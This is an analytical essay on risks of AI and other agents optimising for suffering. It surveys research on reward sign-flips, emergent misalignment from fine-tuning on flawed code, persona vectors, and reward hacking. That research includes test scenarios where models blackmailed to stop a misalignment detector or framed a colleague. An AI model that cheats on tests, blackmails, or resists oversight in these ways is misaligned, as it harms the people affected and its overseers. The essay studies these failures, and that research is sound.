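OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that introduced a bug, reversing the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from ordinary English, and the text stayed fluent. Presumably the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so it still worked as intended. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep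 and noticed only once training had finished. OpenAI suggested letting any rater halt training, as workers can on a Toyota production line.

A small mistake had made the training optimise for what people dislike as effectively as it would have optimised for what they like. The instruction about explicit text made this easier, because it gave the raters something definite to mark down. But the model could only add a line or so to a passage from a book, and it made no plans. Its output was the worst possible only in terms of cheerfulness and decency. Developers would also quickly notice a fully reversed reward in a system that people use for work, since the system would start failing at its tasks. A partial reversal like OpenAI's is more worrying, because the system keeps its skills and only its aims are reversed.

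### Aims that are almost right

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, worries about errors like this in far more powerful systems. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he describes "near misses", where an AI's aims are close to what people want but disastrously wrong. His extreme case is an AI given a perfect description of human values with one sign reversed, so that it would try to make everything as bad as possible. In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness, and the creatures suffer from depression or schizophrenia. Their suffering would be a by-product, and Tomasik expects it to be far less concentrated than in the extreme case. An AI that cared only about paperclips would not set out to create such creatures.

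Instructions between people sometimes go wrong in the same way. In 2016 hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign worker told one of Podesta's aides that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply helped the hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

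If Tomasik is right, the danger of a near miss first rises and then falls as developers get better at giving an AI the aims they want. This is because an AI ends up with some irrelevant aim if they make no effort, while complete success leaves no error. Nobody knows whether more research would currently increase or reduce this danger.

Tomasik also offers a rough calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cared about suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a version with its goal reversed would create the full amount. Teaching an AI to care about suffering would do more harm than good if the chance of reversal exceeded about one in a million. The calculation comes out differently for people who care only about creating happiness, because they have much to gain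 and little to lose.

He calls this calculation simplistic, and isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than other failures. An AI with slightly wrong values might still refuse to torture anyone, while one indifferent to suffering might simulate animals in agony whenever that helped with a task.

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a remedy in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. He wants designers to keep any AI as far as possible from designs that would produce such an outcome, so that no single error could turn it into one of them. An AI that aims at exactly what people value fails this test, because its description of what they value also identifies what they dread most. An extortionist could also use that description to decide what to threaten.

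One possible fix is to make the AI rank something harmless as even worse than torture, such as a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If the AI's goals were then reversed, it would cover the universe in such paper. This idea resembles Baumann's platinum sphere. Yudkowsky doubts that a clever AI would keep this ranking, because it would realise that nobody would make the paper unless the AI ranked it so low, and so would leave the ranking out when it designed its successor.

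Yudkowsky would rather not give an AI information about which fates are worse than death. An AI for limited tasks could treat death and anything worse as equally bad, so that if its aims were reversed, it would not seek torture in particular. This advice is harder to follow with language models, because their training data describes many kinds of cruelty. Developers can still try to keep that knowledge from shaping a model's aims, but experiments since 2025 suggest that a little extra training can make the model act on it.

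### Malice from flawed code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

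Two controls suggested that the apparent motive for writing the flawed code mattered. Models did not become misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is probably malicious, so the original training may have taught the model to act like a malicious person as well as to write bad code.

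Some of the same researchers later found the teaching control less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added reminders of the training data to the test questions, such as a mention of a class or an instruction to answer as computer code. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, then asked them what to do when bored on a road trip or a fishing trip. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

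| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | near 0% |
| Flawed code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7% |

A result from a smaller model also counts against the motive explanation. Nadaf found that 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on flawed code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version.

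Emergent misalignment can arise from training on examples that aren't malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) lists studies that found it after training on bad medical advice, competition for audiences, and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Researchers usually have another AI model grade the answers, and a sexist remark or a reckless tip can count as misaligned even if it expresses no wish to hurt anyone. The reported misalignment rates are therefore upper limits on how often the models expressed malice.

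### Villains inside the model

Language models process text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues instructed a model to be evil in some prompts and kind in others, then compared the resulting numbers. The average difference gives a direction in the space, which they called a persona vector. Shifting the numbers in that direction makes the model's answers more evil, and shifting them the opposite way makes the answers less evil. They also found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad data could shift its numbers along such directions.

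This kind of research defines "evil" strictly. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines an evil character as one that harms people "out of malice and hatred" and takes satisfaction in their pain, which is sadism even in the everyday sense. A model that can tell kindness from cruelty may therefore need only a small change to switch from one to the other. An engineer who meant to subtract an evil direction but added it by mistake would push the model towards cruelty, much as the bug did in 2019.

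These characters probably come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that fine-tuning on bad data had strengthened in four models. Turning up single features raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and turning them down brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

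Nadaf looked for such a character in a model not yet fine-tuned on bad data. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless in one case and careful in the other. The directions that distinguished the two cases overlapped across four unrelated subjects 657 times as much as random directions would. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

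The blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have made the training less effective. More importantly for the question of harmful aims, a model can be reckless without wanting to cause harm, just as a reckless doctor doesn't want patients to die.

Li and colleagues dispute that models have one general direction for misbehaviour. The directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and flawed code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's direction reduced its misaligned answers from about 4% to 1%, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15%. So a model probably has several mechanisms that produce bad behaviour, and suppressing one may activate another.

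### From cheating to blackmail

Developers sometimes accidentally reward AI models for cheating during training. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass tests may learn to make a program exit before the tests run. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that models which learned such tricks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

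In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in another company's model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

In both studies, when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but became much less misaligned in other ways. This fits the idea that training teaches a model about its own character, since cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character. However, another team tried the same remedy on different models and found no measurable benefit.

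Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same result in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but these stated opinions were a poor guide to how further training would change it. After learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

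In two of the three tests, the model could gain something by causing harm. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation so that its firm would expand AI trading. A model that chose harm in these tests would be using it as a means to an end, which is closer to ruthlessness than to sadism.

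### Whether the malice would last

To shape the long-run future, a wish to harm would have to survive further training and guide an AI's actions for years. Most of the malice in these experiments looks much less robust than that. Li and colleagues found that answers became less harmful as questions got further from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varied a lot between questions.

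Superficial changes had large effects too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, misaligned answers fell by about half, although the content was the same. Adding random fragments of text to the end of a question could shift the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100. An agent that really wanted people to suffer would be unlikely to change its answers this much because of a few extra characters.

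Some of the behaviour looks like role-play triggered by the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given the instruction and almost never without it. Some also called themselves Hitler when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, apparently responding to the familiar words regardless of their meaning.

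*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the alternative possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. Such a model might say cruel things without having moved towards any one cruel character.

Li and colleagues go further and deny that fine-tuning produces a general evil character. They point out that models given plain instructions to be evil did not, on average, become less harmful as questions moved away from the fine-tuning data. But the four models they compared differed widely. In one, harmfulness fell with distance as much as it did after fine-tuning, and in another it rose. These results vary too much to settle what fine-tuning does to a model's character.

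Further training removes much of the misbehaviour, though less easily than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned model on about 40 examples of good financial advice. This seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

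Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, their model still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that contained a reminder of the flawed code. At that rate, a billion such questions would produce about four million misaligned answers. According to the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), severe misbehaviour that grows out of reward hacking can also survive later safety training. The remaining misbehaviour resembles a conditional aim, but a request for computer code is not a reason to hate people, so the request looks more like a trigger for a habit than a motive for hostility.

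A habit can still be dangerous, because if an AI agent with access to real email plays a blackmailer, it blackmails a real person. A temporary character could also have lasting effects if a system adopted it while choosing the training data for its successor, but none of these experiments tested that. Most used short conversations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about agents that work on their own for days.

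### Hostility and indifference

Most people who worry about misaligned AI expect it to be indifferent to humans rather than hostile. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes it as a "powerful but morally indifferent optimization process", and Yudkowsky expects most simple goals to lead to human extinction but nothing worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point about the vast space of possible preferences supports this view.

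But counting possible goals is as doubtful a guide to language models as it is to minds descended from humans, because the models learn from writing by people who care a great deal about one another, as friends or as enemies. Training on a few thousand bad examples can push a model towards a character like a fictional villain, which almost none of the goals in a random sample would produce. Both hostile and kind AI are therefore likelier than a count of possible goals would suggest. Kind AI is also likelier because developers deliberately reward kindness.

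The experiments so far give more reason to expect lasting indifference or ruthlessness than lasting malice. But an indifferent AI could still cause suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, points out that an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would need to do science and run factories. It might experiment on sentient creatures or design sentient workers.

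## Whether others could contain or buy off a harmful agent

An agent that wanted suffering would probably have neighbours with other goals. They might stop it by force, restrain it by law or pay it to do something harmless. How hard they tried would depend partly on whom it was hurting.

### Coalitions and law

States that agree on little else sometimes unite against one that threatens them all, as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. They are slower to act to protect people in other countries. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million Cambodians, and for most of that time no foreign army tried to stop it. Vietnam overthrew the regime mainly because Khmer Rouge troops had been raiding Vietnamese villages.

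Some Cambodians escaped and told reporters what was happening. If an agent created minds in order to hurt them, those minds might have no relatives, no country and no way to send a message. Suppose ten powers could jointly stop the agent by spending 100 units of resources. If each of them stands to lose 30 units to the agent, they would lose 300 in total, so they have a clear reason to share the expense. If the agent hurts only minds it created, and each power would contribute at most 5 units out of compassion, they can raise only 50, so they leave the agent alone even though all ten would like somebody to stop it.

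Law can protect such victims if the agent lives under a government. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to ill-treat cattle, even though cattle had no political power and most members of Parliament presumably ate beef. A ban on cruelty for its own sake should be easier to pass than a ban on factory farming, because few people make money from such cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that majorities will forbid things that only a minority values, but a ban on sadism would be welcome.

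The law protects less well when the majority shares the harmful aim, for example when most voters want heretics to suffer. It also depends on somebody noticing the crime, and a computer running minds in agony may look much like one forecasting the weather from the outside.

### Moral trade

Neighbours unable to fight a harmful agent might still be able to buy it off. Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce the idea with a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because he wants them more than their owners do.

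People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, he can start recycling in return for her no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people with fairly ordinary values could divide the galaxies within reach with utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted if the first turned the Milky Way into its idea of paradise and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies.

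Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, explains why enemies might prefer a deal to a fight. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering even if the ecosystems disappear. Suppose each side values total control of the future at 100 and losing at 0, and has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 50 to each. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and to replace some of the rest with lifelike robots that feel nothing. If each side values this outcome at 60, both prefer it to fighting. As in the earlier case of the conservationists, no such deal would be possible if one side wanted only for the animals to suffer.

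As Tomasik admits, the terms also depend on power. The side more likely to win a fight can demand more, and those who cannot fight get nothing unless somebody else bargains for them. The victims of a sadist would depend entirely on altruists with something to offer.

Moral trade is surprisingly rare today. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could stop spending money that only offsets the other side's, and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. He suspects that each side overestimates how much its own money achieves, and that donors may care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help by finding good deals and making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of trust,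 but they wouldn't persuade donors who mainly want to show their allegiance.

### Paying a sadist to abstain

Suppose a sadist controls ten star systems and plans to fill them with minds in agony. He also likes palaces, but a system full of palaces pleases him only half as much as a system full of agony. If he built palaces instead, he would lose half his satisfaction, so he would agree to give up the torture only in exchange for at least ten more systems to fill with palaces.

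His altruistic neighbours use their star systems for happy minds. If they think a system full of agony is three times as bad as a system full of happiness is good, they would give up to 30 systems to prevent the torture. Any transfer of between 10 and 30 systems therefore benefits both sides. If they give him 20, for example, the sadist ends up with 30 systems of palaces, which he likes as much as 15 systems of agony. The altruists lose 20 systems of happiness and prevent something they consider as bad as losing 30.

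The range shrinks as the sadist's interest in other things declines.

| Value of a system of palaces to the sadist, compared with a system of agony | Lowest price he would accept | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 3.3 systems | Yes |
| Half | 10 systems | Yes |
| A quarter | 30 systems | No, they only break even |
| A tenth | 90 systems | No |
| Nothing | No price is enough | No |

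The altruists would also need some way to hold him to the bargain, such as paying in instalments.

Such deals may also reward people for pretending to be malicious. A neighbour with no interest in torture could announce similar plans and collect the same 20 systems. Stopping a real sadist is worth 30 systems to the altruists, so they lose by giving 20 to everyone if there is more than one pretender for every two sadists. If they could negotiate the amount down to 10, they could give it to up to two pretenders for each sadist without losing.

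One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's own examples of moral trade, buying a caged bird to set it free, has this problem. Many Buddhists in parts of Asia buy and release birds as an act of merit, and trappers catch wild birds to sell for release.

Worse, an agent might create a real sadist, or become one, in the hope of being paid. The altruists could offer payment only to agents already known to be cruel. But the best evidence of cruelty is a history of hurting people, so this policy would reward those who had started early. A single unexpected settlement would avoid this if nobody expected another. Without such precautions, paying agents not to cause harm is hard to distinguish from giving in to extortion.

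### When each side values every extra unit equally

The division of the galaxies works because people who want an ordinary paradise need only one galaxy. If both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible and valued each one equally, every galaxy one group received would be an equal loss to the other. Splitting a hundred galaxies evenly would give each side 50, which is no better on average than an even chance of winning them all. The only gain would come from avoiding the losses of a war.

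Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that the two sides could get round this by finding a single use of resources that satisfies both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society whose members have both. But if each side's ideal is very specific, a mixture may be worth little to either.

Having similar values does not necessarily make bargaining easier. Two people who care most about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

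A mixed solution is even less likely for a sadist and an altruist, because the altruist wants to prevent the very suffering the sadist wants. A substitute like Tomasik's unfeeling robot animals might satisfy someone who enjoys the spectacle of cruelty, but not a sadist who wanted the suffering to be real and could check whether it was.

The sadist in the example was willing to sell because he also wanted palaces, and that desire was as hard to satisfy as his desire for suffering. Even so, the amount he demanded rose in proportion to what he owned. If he held 40% of the galaxy, altruists who held the rest would have to give him at least another 40%, leaving themselves with 20%.

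A deal might have been impossible if the sadist had tired of palaces quickly. With ten star systems, he could already have built every palace he wanted, and the altruists would have nothing left to offer him. If he tired quickly of cruelty instead, he would give up most of it for very little. This would not help with sadists who never tire of cruelty.

Some agents would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines one that thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the value it could get from all the matter, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

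People who consider something sacred are more common, and Tomasik notes that offering them money for it tends to make them less willing to compromise. They may still trade one sacred thing for another. A fanatic who believed in a duty to punish heretics might be insulted by an offer of star systems but accept control of a holy site.

### Attack and defence between distant settlements

If a harmful agent refused every offer, its neighbours might try to conquer it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, considers a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one spread throughout the Milky Way and the other throughout Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away.

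Known physics seems to allow lasers that could vaporise a planet from 2.5 million light-years away. But an attacker would see the target where it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit despite this delay, but a habitat could avoid the beam by changing course at random.

Missiles could correct their aim as they approached, but a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light could give defenders more than 250,000 years of warning, and they would only have to nudge it off course. Ships carrying an invasion force would have to slow down before arriving, which could take thousands of years and would be easy to see.

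Millidge concludes that a well-prepared civilisation could defend its galaxy with far fewer resources than anyone else would need to take it. If so, a harmful agent could not easily spread by conquest, but nobody could easily remove it from its own galaxy either. Altruists in our galaxy who saw signs of mass torture in Andromeda would be seeing events from 2.5 million years earlier. Their lasers and missiles could kill the victims but not free them.

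Even if defence took few resources, it would not stop spiteful attacks completely. An agent that did not care about gaining from its attacks could bombard another galaxy indefinitely, and the inhabitants would have to stay scattered and keep moving. Altruists could besiege a sadist in the same way. 80,000 Hours, in a programme based on Millidge's essay, suggests that an attacker who objected to something another civilisation was doing might use fewer resources by negotiating an end to it than by attacking.

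Defence has a much smaller advantage at short distances, because attackers from a neighbouring star would have information only years out of date. Civilisations that still depend on planets are also easy to destroy, because anyone can predict a planet's orbit. The best time to stop a harmful agent would therefore be early, before it had spread and scattered. But it may also be hardest to recognise then, because a patient agent would still be behaving well.

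Millidge, who is not a physicist, assumes that nobody will find a way to travel faster than light. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), worries about a different kind of weapon, which could destroy a whole galaxy from a single settlement. Possible examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Stone thinks that if there were perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent settlements, one would almost inevitably cause such a disaster eventually. A sadist would not want to use such a weapon, because it would end all suffering, but could threaten to use it.

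A commenter named Lukas replied that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and prevent them from doing anything so dangerous. Such monitors could also stop settlers from torturing anyone, which a distant government could not do.

Peace between settlements would not by itself prevent torture within them. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an earlier warning by Torres, Milan Ćirković rejects the idea that settling space would lead to a war of all against all. But he agrees that any plan for space should take suffering risks into account.

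Agreements over such distances would also be hard to check. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that spans 110 million light years. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. The congress could send inspectors, but the locals might destroy them.

He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone sets out. Each faction could receive its own region, or every expedition could carry the same mixture of factions. Separate regions would probably cause fewer quarrels, but they would give a sadist sole control of a galaxy. In a mixed settlement, the sadist would have neighbours close enough to notice and intervene. That protection would fail if one faction wiped out the others, and distant settlements might never find out.

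### How control could become permanent

An agreement made before the first ships left would have to last for billions of years. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how control might come to last that long. Past rulers have all died, and none could pass on exactly the same values to the next generation. Rebels, foreign enemies and new inventions have also brought down many regimes. Advanced AI could remove all these obstacles to lasting control.

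Suppose a government trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have no goal except enforcing it. The government puts this AI in charge of the police and the army, stores copies in many places, and occasionally restarts the original to check that later versions still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, rather than leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

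Rulers could also make themselves permanent. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need secret police, because they could design citizens who approved of them. A zealot might alter his own mind in a similar way, so that no evidence could shake his faith.

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would keep the regime in power for more than 10,000 years.

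This works only if the regime's position gets safer at each stage. A regime with a 5% risk of losing power at every stage has about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them, and is almost certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill gives good reasons to think technology would reduce the risk, but nobody knows how fast. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the current uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

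The same methods could exclude harmful agents or entrench one. An AI that enforced a permanent ban on creating minds to torture them would protect future victims better than any coalition could, but if it enforced a sadist's will instead, no one could help those victims.

Even a well-meant rule could be harmful if nobody could change it. Britain's 1822 animal cruelty law did not protect dogs or bears, and the courts decided that it did not cover bulls, so bull-baiting remained legal until a new law in 1835. If the 1822 law had been permanent, bull-baiting might never have stopped. One remedy would be to let later generations extend the protection but never reduce it. Somebody would still have to decide which changes counted as extensions, and a sadist would have reason to seek that role.

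### One power or many

Permanent control would be easiest for a power with no rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any great power has a 1% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to use all its resources to cause suffering. The table compares a single power that controls everything with a hundred equal powers whose risks are independent.

| | One power | A hundred equal powers |
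|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is harmful | 1% | 63% |
| Average share of resources used for suffering when that happens | 100% | 1.6% |
| Average share overall | 1% | 1% |

The average share is the same whether there are many powers or only one, so the comparison depends on how the powers affect one another. If there are many, the others may contain the harmful one or buy it off, but they may also threaten and fight one another. A single power would have nobody to fight or extort and could ban torture everywhere, but nobody could stop it if it was the torturer.

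The 1% estimate is probably too low for a power that one person has seized, since malevolent people may be more likely than others to become dictators. A world government that countries formed by agreement, with power divided among many people, would be much less dangerous in this respect. But it would have no outside competitors, and competition from outside has often forced governments to change. It might also entrench a mistake that all its founders shared.

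Whether a small harmful share of resources is tolerable depends on how much weight we give suffering. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives figures for executed threats that apply equally to a sadist's territory. If good and bad count equally, putting 1% of resources to the worst possible use lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad counts a hundred times as much as good, that 1% outweighs everything good.

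On the second view, a world with a hundred powers has a 63% chance of being bad overall, though often by a small margin. A world with one power has only a 1% chance of being bad, but if it is, it will contain nothing but suffering. The two worlds are equal in value on average, so the choice between them depends on attitudes to risk and on how well many powers could restrain one another.

An intermediate arrangement would put many powers under one narrow law. Each could keep its own religion and economy, while AI monitors in every settlement prevented a short list of crimes, such as creating minds to torment them. Most people could agree to this without giving up anything they cared about. Fanatics who wanted a hell for unbelievers would object, and so might companies that found pain useful in training digital workers, if the list banned that too. The monitors would have to be strong enough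 to overrule any settlement, so anyone who wanted to cause large-scale harm would try to gain control of them before the first ships left.

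## How likely harmful optimisation is and how much of the future it might shape

People may mean quite different things when they say that harmful optimisation is likely. They may mean that someone, somewhere, will pursue suffering for its own sake, that such agents will control a noticeable share of the world's resources, or even that the harm they do will outweigh everything good.

Harmful optimisers will almost certainly exist, because some exist already. Some criminals, for example, keep searching for new ways to cause strangers pain, but they control almost nothing.

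In a larger future, harmful optimisers are more likely to exist but need not control a larger share of it. Suppose people found a million independent settlements, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling under a ruler who wants to fill it with suffering. We would expect about ten such rulers, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. But on average they would control 0.001% of the territory. With a billion settlements, we would expect about 10,000 of these rulers, and their average share would still be 0.001%.

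The average share would be the same if there were a 1 in 100,000 chance of a single flaw that could turn every settlement to harm at once, for example because they all ran on copies of the same AI. But there would then almost certainly be no harmful optimisers at all. So we can infer very little about how much of the future harmful optimisers will shape from the chance that they exist.

### Comparing the good with the harm

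A simple formula shows when harm would outweigh good:

*V* = *g* − *wh*

Here *g* is the share of resources that agents use to produce as much good as possible, and *h* is the share they use to produce as much harm as possible. A unit of resources spent on harm is *w* times as bad as a unit spent on good is good. A future that used everything for good would have a value of 1. The formula ignores resources used for other purposes, which the comparison with side effects below includes. Harm outweighs good when *h* is greater than *g*/*w*.

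For a future that spends 1% of its resources on executed threats, the formula gives the same results as Forethought. If the other 99% goes to good and *w* is 1, the value is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Half of the 0.02 loss is the harm itself, and half is the good those resources could have produced. If *w* is 100, the value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so the future is slightly worse than nothing.

This example assumes that people put everything else to its best use, which Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect. If a future would be worth 0.1 without threats, the top of MacAskill's 5–10% range, devoting 1% of resources to threats would cancel out its value at a *w* of only 10. The table shows the largest share of resources that could go to harm before the harm outweighed the good.

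| Share used for good | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 | *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The two shares, *g* and *h*, may not vary independently. A reader of one of Carl Shulman's posts pointed out that more benevolence could increase both, because people who care about others are easier to extort. A future full of competitors who cared only about growth might contain little deliberate good or harm.

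The future can also be very likely to be good and still have a negative expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a tenth of all resources goes to good and none to harm, and a 1% chance that a sadist gets everything. If *w* is 20, the expected value is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 20, or about −0.1. The claims that the future will probably be good and that its expected value is negative can therefore both be true.

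MacAskill's comparison of the best and worst futures can be put in the same terms. If those were the only two possibilities, the expected value would be positive only if the best future was more than *w* times as likely as the worst. Evidence about human motives gives some support for a large ratio between these probabilities. In the experiment with Slovak adults, about four and a half times as many people paid to give a stranger money as paid to destroy a stranger's money. People who want as much suffering as possible must be far rarer than people who would destroy a stranger's euro, so the relevant ratio is probably much higher. It could easily exceed 10, but no existing evidence could show that it exceeds 10,000, so whether the expected value is positive depends heavily on *w*.

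### Whether agony is easier to produce than bliss

The weight *w* is the ratio of suffering to happiness that the same resources could produce, multiplied by how much a unit of suffering matters relative to a unit of happiness. If a given amount of energy could produce twice as much suffering as happiness, and each unit of suffering mattered five times as much, *w* would be 10.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman guessed that purpose-built hardware would produce pain and pleasure equally efficiently. Both kinds of experience may need connections to conscious reflection, memory and decision-making, and he saw no reason why these would take more energy for one than for the other. If he is right, even weakly benevolent agents could make the future good by this measure, provided they produced moderately more purpose-built happiness than others produced purpose-built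 suffering.

People's experience suggests that the worst pains are much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might still have had, whereas mating once usually adds far fewer, so selection could have made injury hurt more than sex feels good. Lukas Gloor, who writes about suffering risks, adds that animals able to give themselves unlimited pleasure would neglect everything else. Selection would have removed them, but there was no similar pressure against animals able to give themselves unlimited pain. These arguments explain why humans rarely feel extreme pleasure, but they don't show that it is impossible, because a designer who wanted to create bliss would not have to keep an animal alive and breeding.

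Another reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant states might also be rarer and harder to maintain. Shulman replied that pain accompanies damage in animals because evolution linked the two, and that artificial minds need not have the same link. This is a good answer for minds cut off from the world, but it is less convincing for minds whose happiness depends on their lives actually going well, because arranging a good life probably takes more work than ruining one.

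Knutsson objects that nobody has defined the units, and compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling that a subject can detect. Researchers might be able to measure these in people who feel mild pleasure or pain, but it is much harder to say what they would be in a fish, let alone in future hardware. A machine designed to produce as many of them as possible might not seem to be suffering severely.

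Shulman also wrote that the symmetry seems to hold, judging by data such as the choices agents make. Knutsson asks how existing data of this kind could support a claim about hardware that nobody has built. He also notes that even if the best hardware for each produced the same number of units per joule, the worst agony could be far more intense than the greatest bliss. This would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks that one person's agony is worse than a mild discomfort spread among millions.

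In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension, which offers a partial answer to the problem of units. If he is right, they could share a scale, as temperatures above and below freezing do. But the scale might extend further in one direction than the other, just as temperature has a lowest possible value but no obvious highest one.

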